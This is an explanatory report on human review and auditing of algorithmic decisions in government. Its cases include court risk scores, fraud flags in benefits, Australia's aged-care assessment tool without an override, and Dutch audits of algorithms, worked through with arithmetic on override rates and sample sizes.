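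Judges do use risk scores in some places. Lee and colleagues summarise a study by Stevenson and Doleac of felony sentencing in Virginia, where higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. But judges treated young defendants leniently despite their high scores, and used the scores less over time. The hoped-for gains in public safety did not appear. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the wider research, most of it American, and conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that there is little evidence on when overrides help.

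Prison staff in Catalonia agree with a reoffending tool called RisCanvi 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of the people it predicts will reoffend do so, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. The two figures can't be compared directly, because the 18% covers only predictions of reoffending, while the agreement rate seems to cover all assessments, most of which could be easy low-risk cases. The interface may explain some of the agreement. Staff see the tool's assessment first and then press a button to confirm or modify it, so they never record a judgement of their own.

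The largest recent field experiment took place in college admissions. Lee and colleagues trained two models on slightly different past data and used them to score 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2022 cycle. The models were about equally accurate overall but put 14,305 applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each application, the researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officers saw.

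Applicants whose officers saw the higher of the two scores were 0.42 percentage points more likely to be admitted, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The researchers say their data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point, which means officers did not mechanically follow the score. But a smaller effect could still matter to rejected applicants. The university admitted only about 4% of the applicants on whom the models disagreed, so an effect of one point would mean roughly a quarter more admissions.

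The study also can't show that the admissions officers were catching errors, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. The officers may have given the score little weight, or relied on it but discounted small differences. And there is no agreed right answer about whom a college should admit, so nobody could count their mistakes.

### Why some reviewers do better than others

What reviewers know that the model doesn't probably explains much of the difference between these results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three things that can influence a judge's prediction: recorded facts that the model also has, relevant facts that it lacks, and noise such as tiredness or a defendant's manner. A reviewer can improve on a good model mainly by using the relevant facts it lacks, but noise can make the reviewer's predictions worse.

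Sele and Chugunova's participants had no extra facts, so most of what they added was noise. A hotline screener, however, can draw on the caller's account as well as the score. Lee and colleagues report that Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in a randomised study of algorithm-assisted student advising at Georgia State University, estimated that advisers had plausibly based about two-thirds of their interventions on context the algorithm didn't have. HMRC acted without such additional information when it postponed the payroll check.

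Reviewers' expertise explains less of their performance than one might expect. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were professionals, and so were the recruiters and bankers whose choices took on the generic model's bias. Experience may help reviewers recognise which extra facts matter, but it can also make them confident in impressions that have no predictive value. Sele and Chugunova suggest that experts might have relied less on the recommendations than the students in their study did, and done worse as a result.

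Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong, and many never do. A judge sometimes hears about a new arrest after releasing a defendant, but never learns whether a detained defendant would have come back to court. Because this feedback covers only one kind of mistake, it could make even a careful judge too harsh. Gaudeul and colleagues report that recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's follow-up interviews complained that they got no feedback on their own performance or the AI's, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override it. Benefits reviewers could face a similar problem if claimants give up instead of appealing, since a wrong suspension would then look like a correct one.

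Reviewers with heavy workloads have less time for each file, and they may also have a limited number of overrides. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) model a caseworker who can depart from the standard rule only so many times, because housing places are scarce or managers object. The caseworker should override the rule only if the benefit is greater than the value of saving the override for a later case.

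Suppose a caseworker has two cases left and can override the model in only one. If overriding helps in half of all cases, by an average of 10 points when it does, then saving the override for the second case gains 5 points on average. The caseworker should therefore not use it on the first case if it would gain only 4 points there, even though the person in that case would be better off.

Records from homelessness services in St. Louis are consistent with some rationing of this kind. Caseworkers departed from the usual assignment more often in favour of a type of housing when places in it had recently come free. They also overrode most on Mondays and early in the financial year, though Pokharel and colleagues note that staffing and intake schedules could explain the timing. Pokharel and colleagues reconstructed the "usual assignment" from past decisions, and in their model caseworkers override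 to help people who would benefit more, not to correct mistakes. The findings are therefore a weak basis for estimating how many wrong flags a busy benefits office misses. But a low override rate may reflect a shortage of places or managers' limited patience with overrides, and agencies should check for that before interpreting it as agreement with the predictive model.

Who would be blamed for a mistake can also affect reviewers' decisions. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail decisions that judges made with and without an algorithmic recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. She argues that the recommendation may have made mistakes less damaging for judges, because they could point to it if something went wrong.

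Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. The judges responded to scrutiny but did not get better at using the tool, so publicity alone is unlikely to fix weak review.

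### Whether overrides help

The rarity of errors also affects reviewers, as arithmetic alone can show. The invented agency's reviewers reverse half of the wrong flags and 5% of the correct ones. These rates stay the same throughout the table, and only the number of wrong flags among the 2,000 changes. An error here means either an unjustified suspension or a justified one that a reviewer cancelled.

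| Wrong flags (of 2,000) | Wrong flags reversed | Correct flags reversed | Errors without review | Errors with review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 200 | 80 | 400 | 280 |
| 182 | 91 | 91 | 182 | 182 |
| 40 | 20 | 98 | 40 | 118 |

Review reduces the number of errors by 120 when one flag in five is wrong, but the same reviewers nearly triple the number when only one in fifty is wrong. Review reduces errors only if *w* × *d* is greater than (1 − *w*) × *f*, where *w* is the share of flags that are wrong, *d* is the share of wrong flags that reviewers detect, and *f* is the share of correct flags that they reverse. For these reviewers, the break-even point is one wrong flag in eleven. If a reviewer overrides flags at random, *d* and *f* are equal, and review reduces errors only if more than half of the flags are wrong.

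If a study finds that overrides lower accuracy in one place, the reviewers there aren't necessarily unusually bad, because they may be checking a better model. The two rates would probably also get worse as errors became rarer, since reviewers are more prone to automation bias when a system is reliable.

The usual reply to this objection is that average accuracy isn't the purpose of review. Accuracy treats wrongly suspending a payment and wrongly continuing one as equally bad, and few people would agree. With 40 wrong flags, the reviewers prevent 20 unjustified suspensions but also 98 justified ones. That is worthwhile if losing the rent money by mistake is at least five times as bad as continuing a payment that should have stopped. Accuracy can also mislead when the predicted event is rare. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the example of a tool that predicts no one will reoffend, which would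 be over 95% accurate in a population where fewer than 5% do.

Some decisions arguably should depart from the most accurate prediction. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the generic hiring model predicted correctly for 91% of applicants in validation tests and the fair one for 85%. An overseer who cared only about accuracy would have followed the model that discriminated against women. Virginia's judges may also have had good reason to spare young defendants with high scores, if they thought youth called for mercy even where it predicted reoffending. That mercy would count as a mistake in a study that measures only reoffending.

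These are good reasons to let reviewers override a model, but overrides may not make decisions fairer or more merciful. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier paper by Albright on a Kentucky reform that used risk scores to set a recommended bail decision. Judges were more likely to override the recommendation with harsher terms for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants, which worsened racial disparities in detention. Allegheny's screeners used the same kind of discretion and reduced a racial gap. An agency that defends its reviewers on grounds of fairness therefore needs to check whether their overrides are harsher or more lenient than the recommendations, and whom they affect.

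Green is right to put the burden of proof on the agency, but his claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad. The Allegheny screeners and the best tenth of the judges show that some can, particularly when they have relevant facts the model lacks. The evidence gives much less reason to expect good results from reviewers who see only the score and the data behind it.

Good reviewers also don't make up for a poor model. Green argues that if an agency trusts its model so little that it counts on frequent overrides, it should improve the model or stop using it.

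## Setting up case review and testing whether it works

An agency that relies on reviewers has to decide which cases they see, what they know about each one, how long they have, and what happens to them when they disagree with the model. Two European regulators have published detailed advice on these choices. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), consulted on a draft called *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) in March 2025 and announced the final guidance that July in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). The EDPS published a TechDispatch, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), and then, in May 2026, a *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which EU institutions can use to assess themselves. None of this advice is binding, and much of it is based on laboratory findings and single cases, so an agency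 that follows it still has to test its own reviewers.

### Which cases reach a reviewer

Every flag that could stop someone's payment should go to a reviewer. Reviewing only a sample, as agencies with large volumes may prefer to do, protects few people. At the invented agency, a reviewer who never made a mistake but saw only 10% of the flags would prevent about 40 unjustified suspensions and miss about 360. The EDPS adds that sampling usually happens after decisions have taken effect, and that people outside the sample have no immediate remedy. Sampling is more useful for monitoring a system, especially if the agency samples more heavily from high-stakes cases or those where the model's confidence is low.

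If the queue contains only flags, reviewers come to expect everyone in it to be suspicious. In its draft, the AP suggests adding randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select. Suppose the agency mixes 500 unflagged claims into the 2,000 flagged ones without marking them. Reviewers can no longer assume that the model flagged the person whose claim they are reviewing, and the agency gets a first sample of the 48,000 claims that the model did not flag. This also adds a quarter to the reviewers' work and intrudes on some people whom nobody suspected. The AP warns that a request for more information can burden the person who receives it, so reviewers should start with what the agency already holds.

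### What the reviewer sees, and when

People tend to hold on to the first piece of information they get, which psychologists call anchoring. A reviewer who opens a file headed "potential fraudster" starts from that label. Both regulators therefore suggest that reviewers sometimes record their own judgement before they see the output. At the benefits agency, the reviewer would read the claim, record whether to suspend it, and then see the score. If the score conflicted with that judgement, the reviewer would look again and make a final decision. The agency would keep both judgements, a record that Catalonia's prison staff don't leave, so it could see how often the score changed a reviewer's mind and in which direction.

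Hiding the score achieves little if the model flagged every case in the queue, which is another reason to mix in unflagged claims. Having reviewers judge a case before they see the score takes longer, and the EDPS suggests it for tasks that aren't urgent. An agency that doesn't have time to do this for every case could do it for one in ten, chosen at random.

Once reviewers have made a first judgement, they need to know why the model flagged the claim. A score of 0.5 means little to someone who doesn't know what went into it or how it compares with other scores, and showing a score in red can give the impression that the claimant has already committed fraud. The AP proposes naming the particular risk instead of giving one general score, such as "declared rent differs from the landlord's record" for a benefit claim, which gives the reviewer something to check. The EDPS recommends providing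 plain-language summaries and confidence scores, and masking sensitive data that the reviewer doesn't need. But it also cites an experiment with 220 clinicians in which simple explanations attached to wrong treatment recommendations made the clinicians' choices less accurate.

Reviewers most need the facts that the model lacks. The AP gives the examples of a misplaced comma that makes an ordinary amount look like fraud and an address field that is empty because the person's address is protected. To catch such errors, a reviewer must be able to open the source documents, correct the record and, if necessary, call the claimant.

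### Minutes per case

The AP doesn't set a standard review time, because the time needed depends on the decision. It suggests going through the process several times with reviewers, on synthetic files if necessary, to see how long they take. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other duties during review, and rest periods after high-stakes or distressing decisions.

A maximum caseload works only if the model flags no more cases than reviewers can handle within it. Suppose a proper review at the benefits agency takes 45 minutes. The 2,000 flags then need 1,500 hours, or one person reviewing eight cases a day for 250 days. If managers lower the model's threshold and it produces 4,000 flags, the same person has about 22 minutes for each, or half of the cases have to wait. The agency should therefore choose the threshold with its reviewers' capacity in mind, and hire more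 reviewers before lowering it.

### Reasons and penalties

Some systems require a reason only when the reviewer rejects the output, and the EDPS mentions that operators may need to explain a rejection. This makes agreeing easier. If writing a reason takes five minutes, a reviewer with a doubtful case and a full queue can save that time by confirming the flag, which also leaves no explanation for a manager to question.

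Poland's employment offices had a rule of this kind. Their handbook told advisers that the profiling system recorded every change they made. One adviser recalled that a trainer, who had helped design the tool, warned staff not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. The AP says that advisers rarely went against the algorithm because they feared punishment for errors. They were also overworked and poorly trained, so it is unclear how much of their reluctance came from the duty to explain.

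The AP's draft says that reviewers should be able to justify accepting an output as well as rejecting it. An agency could go further and require a fuller explanation for stopping a payment than for letting it continue. A reviewer who confirms a flag would name the evidence in the file that supports suspension, and one who overrides it would write a line on what the model got wrong. If reviewers confirmed 1,800 flags a year and spent five minutes explaining each, the explanations would take 150 hours, and every suspended claimant would be able to respond to a specific reason.

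Reviewers also need to know that an honest mistake won't damage their careers. The AP would still check the quality of their work, but warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm. The EDPS wants job descriptions to include the power to override, and wants failures to lead to an analysis of root causes instead of a search for someone to blame. It also recommends "stop-the-line" authority, which lets reviewers pause the entire system without reprisal if they suspect a systemic fault. Without it, a reviewer who finds the same data error in three files would correct those three, but colleagues might miss the error in others.

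The EDPS recommends that more than one person independently check decisions with serious effects on people, such as the withdrawal of funds. The effect of adding a second reviewer depends on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose each reviewer catches 30% of the wrong flags and reverses 5% of the correct ones, and their mistakes are independent. If either can reverse a flag, together they catch 204 of the 400 wrong flags but also reverse 156 correct ones. If both must agree, they catch only 36 wrong flags and reverse 4 correct ones. The total number of errors hardly changes (360 with one reviewer, 352 if either can reverse a flag and 368 if both must agree), but who is harmed by them changes a great deal. In practice, the second reviewer would make less difference than this, because both would tend to miss the same difficult cases.

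### Whether the payment stops first

In a letter of 8 August 2025 about selecting people as risks, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) required that significant consequences begin only after meaningful human intervention, and that the selection not automatically have other significant consequences. The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, listed the regulator's concerns in a response, including that meaningful intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the tax authority had not yet been able to demonstrate that it did. An agency therefore needs a record showing that the review came before any significant consequences.

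If a review takes two weeks and the average payment is £100 a week, the benefits agency will pay up to £320,000 on the 1,600 correct flags if it waits for the review before suspending payments, though it can recover some of this. If it suspends first, it withholds £80,000 from the 400 people flagged wrongly. Waiting is therefore justified if withholding a pound from someone entitled to it does more than four times as much harm as paying a pound in error, which is probably true for people who need the money for rent.

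Systems that grant support need a different rule, because waiting for a review could leave someone without it. The agency can start support at the level the system calculated and raise it later if the reviewer disagrees.

### Australia's aged-care tool

Since 1 November 2025, Australia's aged-care assessors have been unable to override the results of the algorithms used in their assessments. An assessor interviews an older person and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm sets the funding level and another sets the priority for home support, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* reports that the eight funding levels run from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and that placing someone one level too low can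 cost them between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. Socialmag's *Aide à domicile* explains that assessors still help to prepare the support plan and can approve certain services, but only within the limits set by the algorithms' results.

Officials told a Senate inquiry that the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, The Medical Republic reports. That budget came out in May 2024, so the May 2025 guidance, which still said assessors could adjust results, was about a year out of date when it appeared. An email in the Department of Health and Aged Care's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) shows that officials were still circulating "dot points on override" on 14 October 2025, less than three weeks before the launch. Lynda Henderson, an aged-care consultant in the working group that helped design the tool, called the result a fundamental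 betrayal of the group's intentions, according to HelloCare (2026).

The department's main argument is that standardisation lets it distribute limited aged-care funding consistently and equitably. If assessors could change the result, two people with the same needs might get different amounts because one had a more generous assessor. Overrides would also cost between A$53 million and A$200 million a year for every 10,000 people whom assessors moved up one level.

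Opposition grew quickly. In February 2026 the independent MP Monique Ryan asked the minister in Parliament whether the reforms were "robo aged care", as Egan (2026) reports in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*. David Batt, a politician from the opposition Coalition, writes in *Aged care assessments from humans not AI* that officials later confirmed 989 requests for review in the tool's first five months, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. Liao gives outcomes for 541 requests. Reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing.

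In a report published on 26 October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Socialmag reports that one family complained that their mother, who has a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite substantial needs. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which summarises The Guardian's coverage, says the department had also failed to check whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. The department had not complied with two recommendations from the public inquiry into Robodebt, which called for automated decisions to be explained in plain language, open to review and monitored by an outside body.

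The department defended its preparation by citing 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, which had informed changes to the classification algorithm. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The Ombudsman did not test whether the current results are clinically correct or estimate how many people get a wrong result.

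One of his ten recommendations was to change the law so that assessment delegates, the officials who formally decide, could substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to an existing process for escalating complex cases, which the Ombudsman had already doubted was enough. On 16 October, ten days before the report, the government had announced a further review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. It has also ordered an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of 2027. A Senate committee has since gone further than the government and recommended a human override at the point of assessment, according to *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* on the news aggregator Head Topics.

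### Does consistency justify removing the override?

The worry about inconsistent assessors is reasonable. Most of the American judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied made overrides no better than random ones, and nobody has shown that aged-care assessors would do better. The Ombudsman did not measure accuracy, so his report doesn't show whether they would.

But an algorithm can only treat people consistently if their answers are comparable, and assessors still collect those answers. For *Clinical staff leaving Single Assessment System jobs as in-person assessments abandoned*, Egan (2026) interviewed two experienced assessors who had quit. They described corner-cutting, poor training and unrealistic caseloads. They may not be typical, but the system was certainly under pressure. In October 2025 about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, for an average of 53.5 days, according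 to the national audit office (ANAO) page *Aged care single assessment system*. A hurried telephone interview and a careful home visit could produce different answers for the same person, and the algorithm would then allocate a different amount of money.

The rules may also treat people with different needs as if they were alike. The Hindustan Times article explains that developers would ideally have tested the assessments against the care people went on to need and how they fared. There is no public evidence that anyone did this for the Australian tool. Instead, experts estimated how much support each set of answers called for. If they underestimated the needs of people with dementia, for example, every applicant with dementia would get too little support.

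Removing the override also creates a new inequality between people who ask for a review and those who don't. Reviewers changed more of the decisions they ruled on than they affirmed. An older person whose daughter pursues a review may therefore get a higher level than a neighbour with the same needs and nobody to fill in the forms. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports the Ombudsman's conclusion that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent".

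On this evidence, the need for consistency justifies controlling overrides but is a weak reason to abolish them. The department could require a second assessor to agree, or cap the change at one level. Before the law changes, it could also test what overrides would do by having assessors record the level they would have chosen, without affecting the payment. A panel of clinicians would then classify a random sample of the same people without seeing the assessors' or the algorithm's levels. If the assessors' levels were closer to the panel's than the algorithm's were, the department would have little reason to withhold the override.

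### Planted test cases

The invented agency can run tests of its own. Suppose that reviewer A reverses 120 wrong flags and 80 correct ones, while reviewer B overrides one flag in ten at random and so reverses 40 wrong flags and 160 correct ones. The log shows the same override rate for both, but they would do very differently on some other measures:

| What the agency measures | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
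| --- | --- | --- |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Planted wrong flags caught, out of 60 | 18 | 6 |
| Overrides that were right | 60% | 20% |
| Confirmed flags that were wrong | 16% | 20% |
| Appeals that succeed | 65% | 71% |
| Unjustified suspensions left | 280 | 360 |

A planted test case is a case with a known right answer that the agency puts in the reviewer's ordinary queue. Airports use the same idea in their Threat Image Projection software, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable times and immediately shows screeners whether they caught or missed them. The EDPS offers this as a model for overseeing automated decisions, and the AP suggests a similar exercise, which it calls mystery shopping. The EDPS also lists the error detection rate among the indicators for management, though none of the five legal regimes requires it.

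The agency could set up a test like this:

- Take closed files in which later evidence settled whether the flag was right, and restore each one to its state on the day of the flag.
- Change the names and identifying details, and make sure that no decision on a planted case can reach the payment system.
- Include correct flags as well as wrong ones. Otherwise a reviewer who reversed everything would get a perfect score.
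- Tell reviewers that the queue contains test cases, but not which ones they are.
- Give reviewers the right answer soon after they decide.

Files from successful appeals are the easiest source of wrong flags for testing reviewers, but they over-represent errors that claimants managed to prove. Invented errors can be too obvious. A reviewer who rightly phones the claimant will also discover the test, unless a colleague answers as the claimant.

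If A's team catches 18 of 60 planted wrong flags, its measured detection rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 43%. If the planted cases are as hard as the real ones, the team leaves between about 230 and 320 of the 400 unjustified suspensions in place. B's team would be expected to catch 6, or 10%, with an interval of about 5% to 20%, so 60 cases are enough to tell these two teams apart but too few to detect a modest improvement. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40%, the agency would need about 350 planted wrong flags before the change and 350 after it.

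The results are even less informative about individuals. If ten people share the 60 cases, each reviews six, and someone with a true detection rate of 30% will miss all six about one time in eight. A manager who disciplined that person would be punishing them for bad luck. The agency should publish results for the team and use individual results only as feedback.

### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another person decides the same case without knowing the first reviewer's decision. The method uses real cases, so nobody has to invent errors. The EDPS recommends recording how often operators agree, but that figure can be misleading. Two reviewers who each override 10% of flags at random will agree on 82% of cases, because both confirm most of them. Two independent reviewers as good as A will agree on 84%.

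The second review has to be better than the first to be useful. The second reviewer needs more time, access to every record and permission to contact the claimant, and someone senior has to use the evidence to settle disagreements. The sample should include overrides as well as confirmed flags. If the agency re-examines 100 overrides from each, it should find that about 60 of A's were right but only 20 of B's. A sample of 200 confirmed flags from each would contain about 31 wrong ones for A and 40 for B, a difference that chance could easily produce.

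The two samples together give a detection rate for real cases. Suppose the agency re-examines all 200 of A's overrides and finds that 120 were right, then re-examines 200 of the 1,800 flags that A confirmed and finds that 31 were wrong. It can estimate that A missed about 280 wrong flags and caught 120 out of 400, or 30%. The 95% interval runs from about 24% to 38%, which is a little narrower than the interval from the planted cases but took 400 careful re-examinations. Any error that the second reviewers also miss will make A's detection rate look higher than it is.

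### What appeals can add

The agency can count appeals at no extra cost, and appeals sometimes reveal facts that no reviewer had. But people choose whether to appeal, which distorts the figures. If, as in the table, half of the wrongly suspended claimants and one in twenty of the other suspended claimants appeal, and the tribunal is always right, then 65% of appeals succeed after A's reviews and 71% after B's. These rates are similar even though A catches three times as many wrong flags. If only one in ten of the wrongly suspended claimants appealed, there would be far fewer successful appeals, even though the agency had made just as many mistakes.

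Appeals are more useful for finding out what went wrong. The agency should record whether each successful appeal succeeded because of a data error, a missing document or the model itself, and use those errors to design the next planted cases. The Australian Ombudsman criticised the department for not using complaints enough to detect faults, according to Socialmag.

In Australia, reviewers changed 132 of the 224 decisions they ruled on, or 59%. This is not the tool's error rate, because people who suspect an error are more likely to ask for a review, and some of the changes may reflect an assessor's wrong entry or an illness that got worse after the interview. The 215 withdrawals are even harder to interpret, because the department would have to call those people to learn whether they had accepted the result or had been too ill to continue.

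## Planning and carrying out an external audit

Appeals and tests of reviewers examine one decision at a time, so they can miss a fault that has affected everyone's score since the model went live. Outside auditors can look for such faults by comparing thousands of cases or reading the software. They list the systems in use, choose which to audit, decide what to cover, get access, test a sample, report their findings, and later check whether the agency fixed the problems.

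Three recent audits show different parts of this work. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits national government spending, checked nine algorithms against basic requirements. The Dutch justice inspectorate recalculated a reoffending score, and the US Treasury's inspector general for tax looked for records of risk and data checks. Audit bodies' freedom to report is affected by who appoints and pays them, but the practical steps are much the same.

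### Listing the systems and choosing among them

Agencies often don't know which algorithms they use. When the Netherlands Court of Audit asked ministries about their predictive and prescriptive algorithms for its 2021 report, almost none had a complete list. In 2024 the court surveyed 70 public bodies, which reported 433 AI systems in current or past use. Only 5% were in the government's public Algorithm Register, so an auditor who started from the register would have missed about 410 systems. The gap is less alarming than it sounds, because 167 of the 433 systems were experiments and about two-thirds mainly served internal work, such as turning speech into text.

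The IRS, the US tax agency, had 126 active AI uses in June 2025. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that 65 of them were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research. By December the IRS inventory had 225 entries, according to the trade website ExecutiveGov. The two counts may follow different rules, but they suggest that an inventory can go out of date within months.

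Auditors should also ask about software that an agency may not count as AI. Dutch probation officers must use OXREC, a score that estimates from 13 characteristics how likely a suspect or offender is to reoffend. The probation service argued that OXREC wasn't an AI system because it doesn't keep learning once it is in use. The justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) disagreed in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), and Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues use the case in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening* to explore where ordinary statistics end and AI begins. The inspectorate thinks that three other scores, for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, aren't AI, because people devised their rules. A list of AI systems could therefore omit three of the service's four reoffending scores. It is safer to ask which software ranks people or places, or recommends what to do about them,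 and to check the answers against purchasing records.

For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Court of Audit selected algorithms by their effect on citizens and businesses and by the risk of irresponsible use. It also wanted both simple and complex algorithms from a range of policy areas, all in current use. The justice inspectorate found seven algorithms at the probation service and examined the four reoffending scores, because staff have to use them and the results reach the courts. It left out, for example, a tool that matches offenders to community service placements.

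An agency's own risk rating is a poor basis for choosing which systems to audit. In its 2024 survey, the Netherlands Court of Audit concluded that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. Auditors can rank the systems themselves by the number of people affected and the harm a wrong output would do. They can also pick one or two systems at random from those the agency rates as low risk.

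### The Court of Audit's nine algorithms

The Court found no comprehensive, practical standard for auditing algorithms, so it wrote one and published it in 2021. The Netherlands Court of Audit framework has five perspectives:

- Governance and accountability: who is responsible for the algorithm, who maintains it, and what the agency has agreed with suppliers.
- Model and data: the quality of the data, possible bias, and whether anyone tests the output.
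- Privacy: compliance with the GDPR, including impact assessments.
- IT general controls: ordinary computer security such as access rights, passwords and back-ups.
- Ethics, which has no separate checklist because its questions are spread over the other four.

The Court first tried the framework on three algorithms. Two of the owners couldn't prove they had the IT risks under control. One reason was that outside companies managed the algorithms, and officials had assumed the companies' controls were sound.

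In 2022, three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements, according to the Court's announcement, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). These three decide whether drivers are medically fit, match traffic fines to number plates, and check whether benefit payments are in order. Six of the nine organisations didn't know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The police had not checked their crime map for bias, and they went on using it until December 2025. The office responsible for identity data had outsourced its software for judging passport photographs and could not independently verify that it judged them correctly.

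These results are weak evidence about Dutch government algorithms in general, since the Court looked for risky ones. They also don't show how many decisions were wrong. A benefits system could have strict access rights, clear contracts and a complete privacy assessment and still apply the wrong income limit. But the agency that awards housing benefit failed because of weak IT controls, which put data at risk but don't necessarily lead to wrong payments.

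### Deciding what to cover

To find wrong decisions, auditors need to cover the data, the model, the software, the reviewers and the outcomes for people. Each can fail while the others are fine, as OXREC shows:

- **Data.** OXREC's weights come from 37,100 Swedish prisoners held between 2001 and 2009. Dutch officers apply them to people who have not been to prison and to suspects whom no court has convicted.
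- **Model.** In the Swedish data, a randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender 75% of the time. For 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012, the figure was 68%. A coin toss would give 50%.
- **Software.** The program that an agency installs may not calculate what the designers intended, even if the design is good.
- **Reviewers.** Officers see the OXREC result just before they record their own conclusion, and a training podcast told them that their judgement without it was no more reliable than tossing a coin. Their conclusion matched the score in 78% of cases in 2023 and 2024.
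- **Outcomes.** *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* does not cover how the scores affected actual advice or sentences.

Auditors also need to check the definitions that staff use when they enter data. In the original study, a person had a job if they did at least four hours of paid work a month. The Dutch service also counts volunteering and looking after children. Its definitions differ from the study's for 11 of the 13 characteristics, so officers could fill in every form correctly and still enter data that the model was not built for.

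### Getting access

Auditors can work from documents, from the system's outputs, or from the code and data. Each kind of access exposes different faults.

| Fault | Documents only | Outputs only | Code, data and logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No impact assessment | Yes | No | No |
| Outdated training data | Yes, if someone recorded the source | Only as poor predictions | Yes |
| Wrong formula in the software | Unlikely | Yes, if auditors know the right formula | Yes |
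| More wrong flags for one group | Only if the agency tested for it | Yes, if auditors know the right answers | Yes, with the same condition |
| Different answers to the same case | Rarely | Yes, by repeating cases | Yes |
| Staff with access they shouldn't have | Only the access rules | No | Yes |

In a document review, auditors read contracts, impact assessments, test reports and manuals, and usually interview staff. This method is cheap enough to use on dozens of systems. But the auditors depend on what the agency chose to write down, and a test report may describe a version of the model that the agency no longer uses.

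In output-only testing, auditors enter cases and look at the results. They might submit two claims that differ only in the claimant's nationality and see whether the score changes. If the correct formula is public, as OXREC's is, they can also calculate the right score themselves and compare. If the supplier keeps the formula secret, a wrong score would look as plausible as a right one. Random testing is also slow to find a fault that only an unusual combination of facts triggers. If one case in 10,000 triggers it, auditors need about 30,000 random cases for a 95% chance of coming across it, whereas a programmer reading the code might notice it in an afternoon.

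A single accuracy figure can hide differences in how a model handles individual cases. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used eight configurations of one language model, GPT-4o, to sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 topics. All eight were between 68.2% and 70.3% accurate, but 24.3% of the questions got different labels depending on the configuration. At the same confidence threshold, the share of questions that would have gone to a human reviewer ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. Keeping only the questions on which all eight agreed raised one configuration's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no label had changed. These numbers don't apply to fraud scores, many of which always give the same answer to the same input. Auditors should still ask which cases the agency left out of its accuracy figure, and how many flags a small change in settings would add or remove.

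Auditors find the most faults when they have access to code and data, but they still need the documents, and the work requires specialist staff. To make this access possible, the agency should write audit rights into its contract before it buys the software, because a supplier has little reason to grant them later. It should also keep a copy of each version of the code and settings, together with the inputs and outputs of every decision. In Yorke's own study, the raw outputs of the first experiment were lost with the cloud environment that stored them, and only 8 of the 17 original configurations remained usable.

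### How many cases to test

Recalculating a score by computer takes very little work, so auditors with full access can rerun a whole year of decisions. They need a sample when someone has to reopen each file, call the claimant or check paper evidence.

If a fault affects 1% of flags, the chance that one randomly chosen flag is free of it is 0.99, and the chance that *n* flags are all free of it is 0.99 to the power *n*. That falls below 5% at *n* = 299, so a random sample of 299 flags has a 95% chance of including at least one affected flag. For a fault that affects 5% of flags, 59 are enough, and for one that affects 0.1%, auditors need 2,995. Dividing three by the share affected gives the approximate sample size. The invented benefits agency has only 2,000 flags, so each flag drawn noticeably reduces the number left, and a sample of 277 would be enough for the 1% fault.

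An auditor can have an affected flag in the sample and not recognise it. One in five of the agency's flags is wrong, so about 60 of the 299 would be wrong, and the fault would account for about three of those at most. An auditor who only reads the files has no obvious way to pick out the three. Recalculating the scores separates them, because if the model is working as designed, the auditor's score will match the agency's even when the flag is wrong. Any mismatch therefore points to a problem in the software or the data. If auditors have to rely on reading and would recognise the fault only half the time, they need 598 flags.

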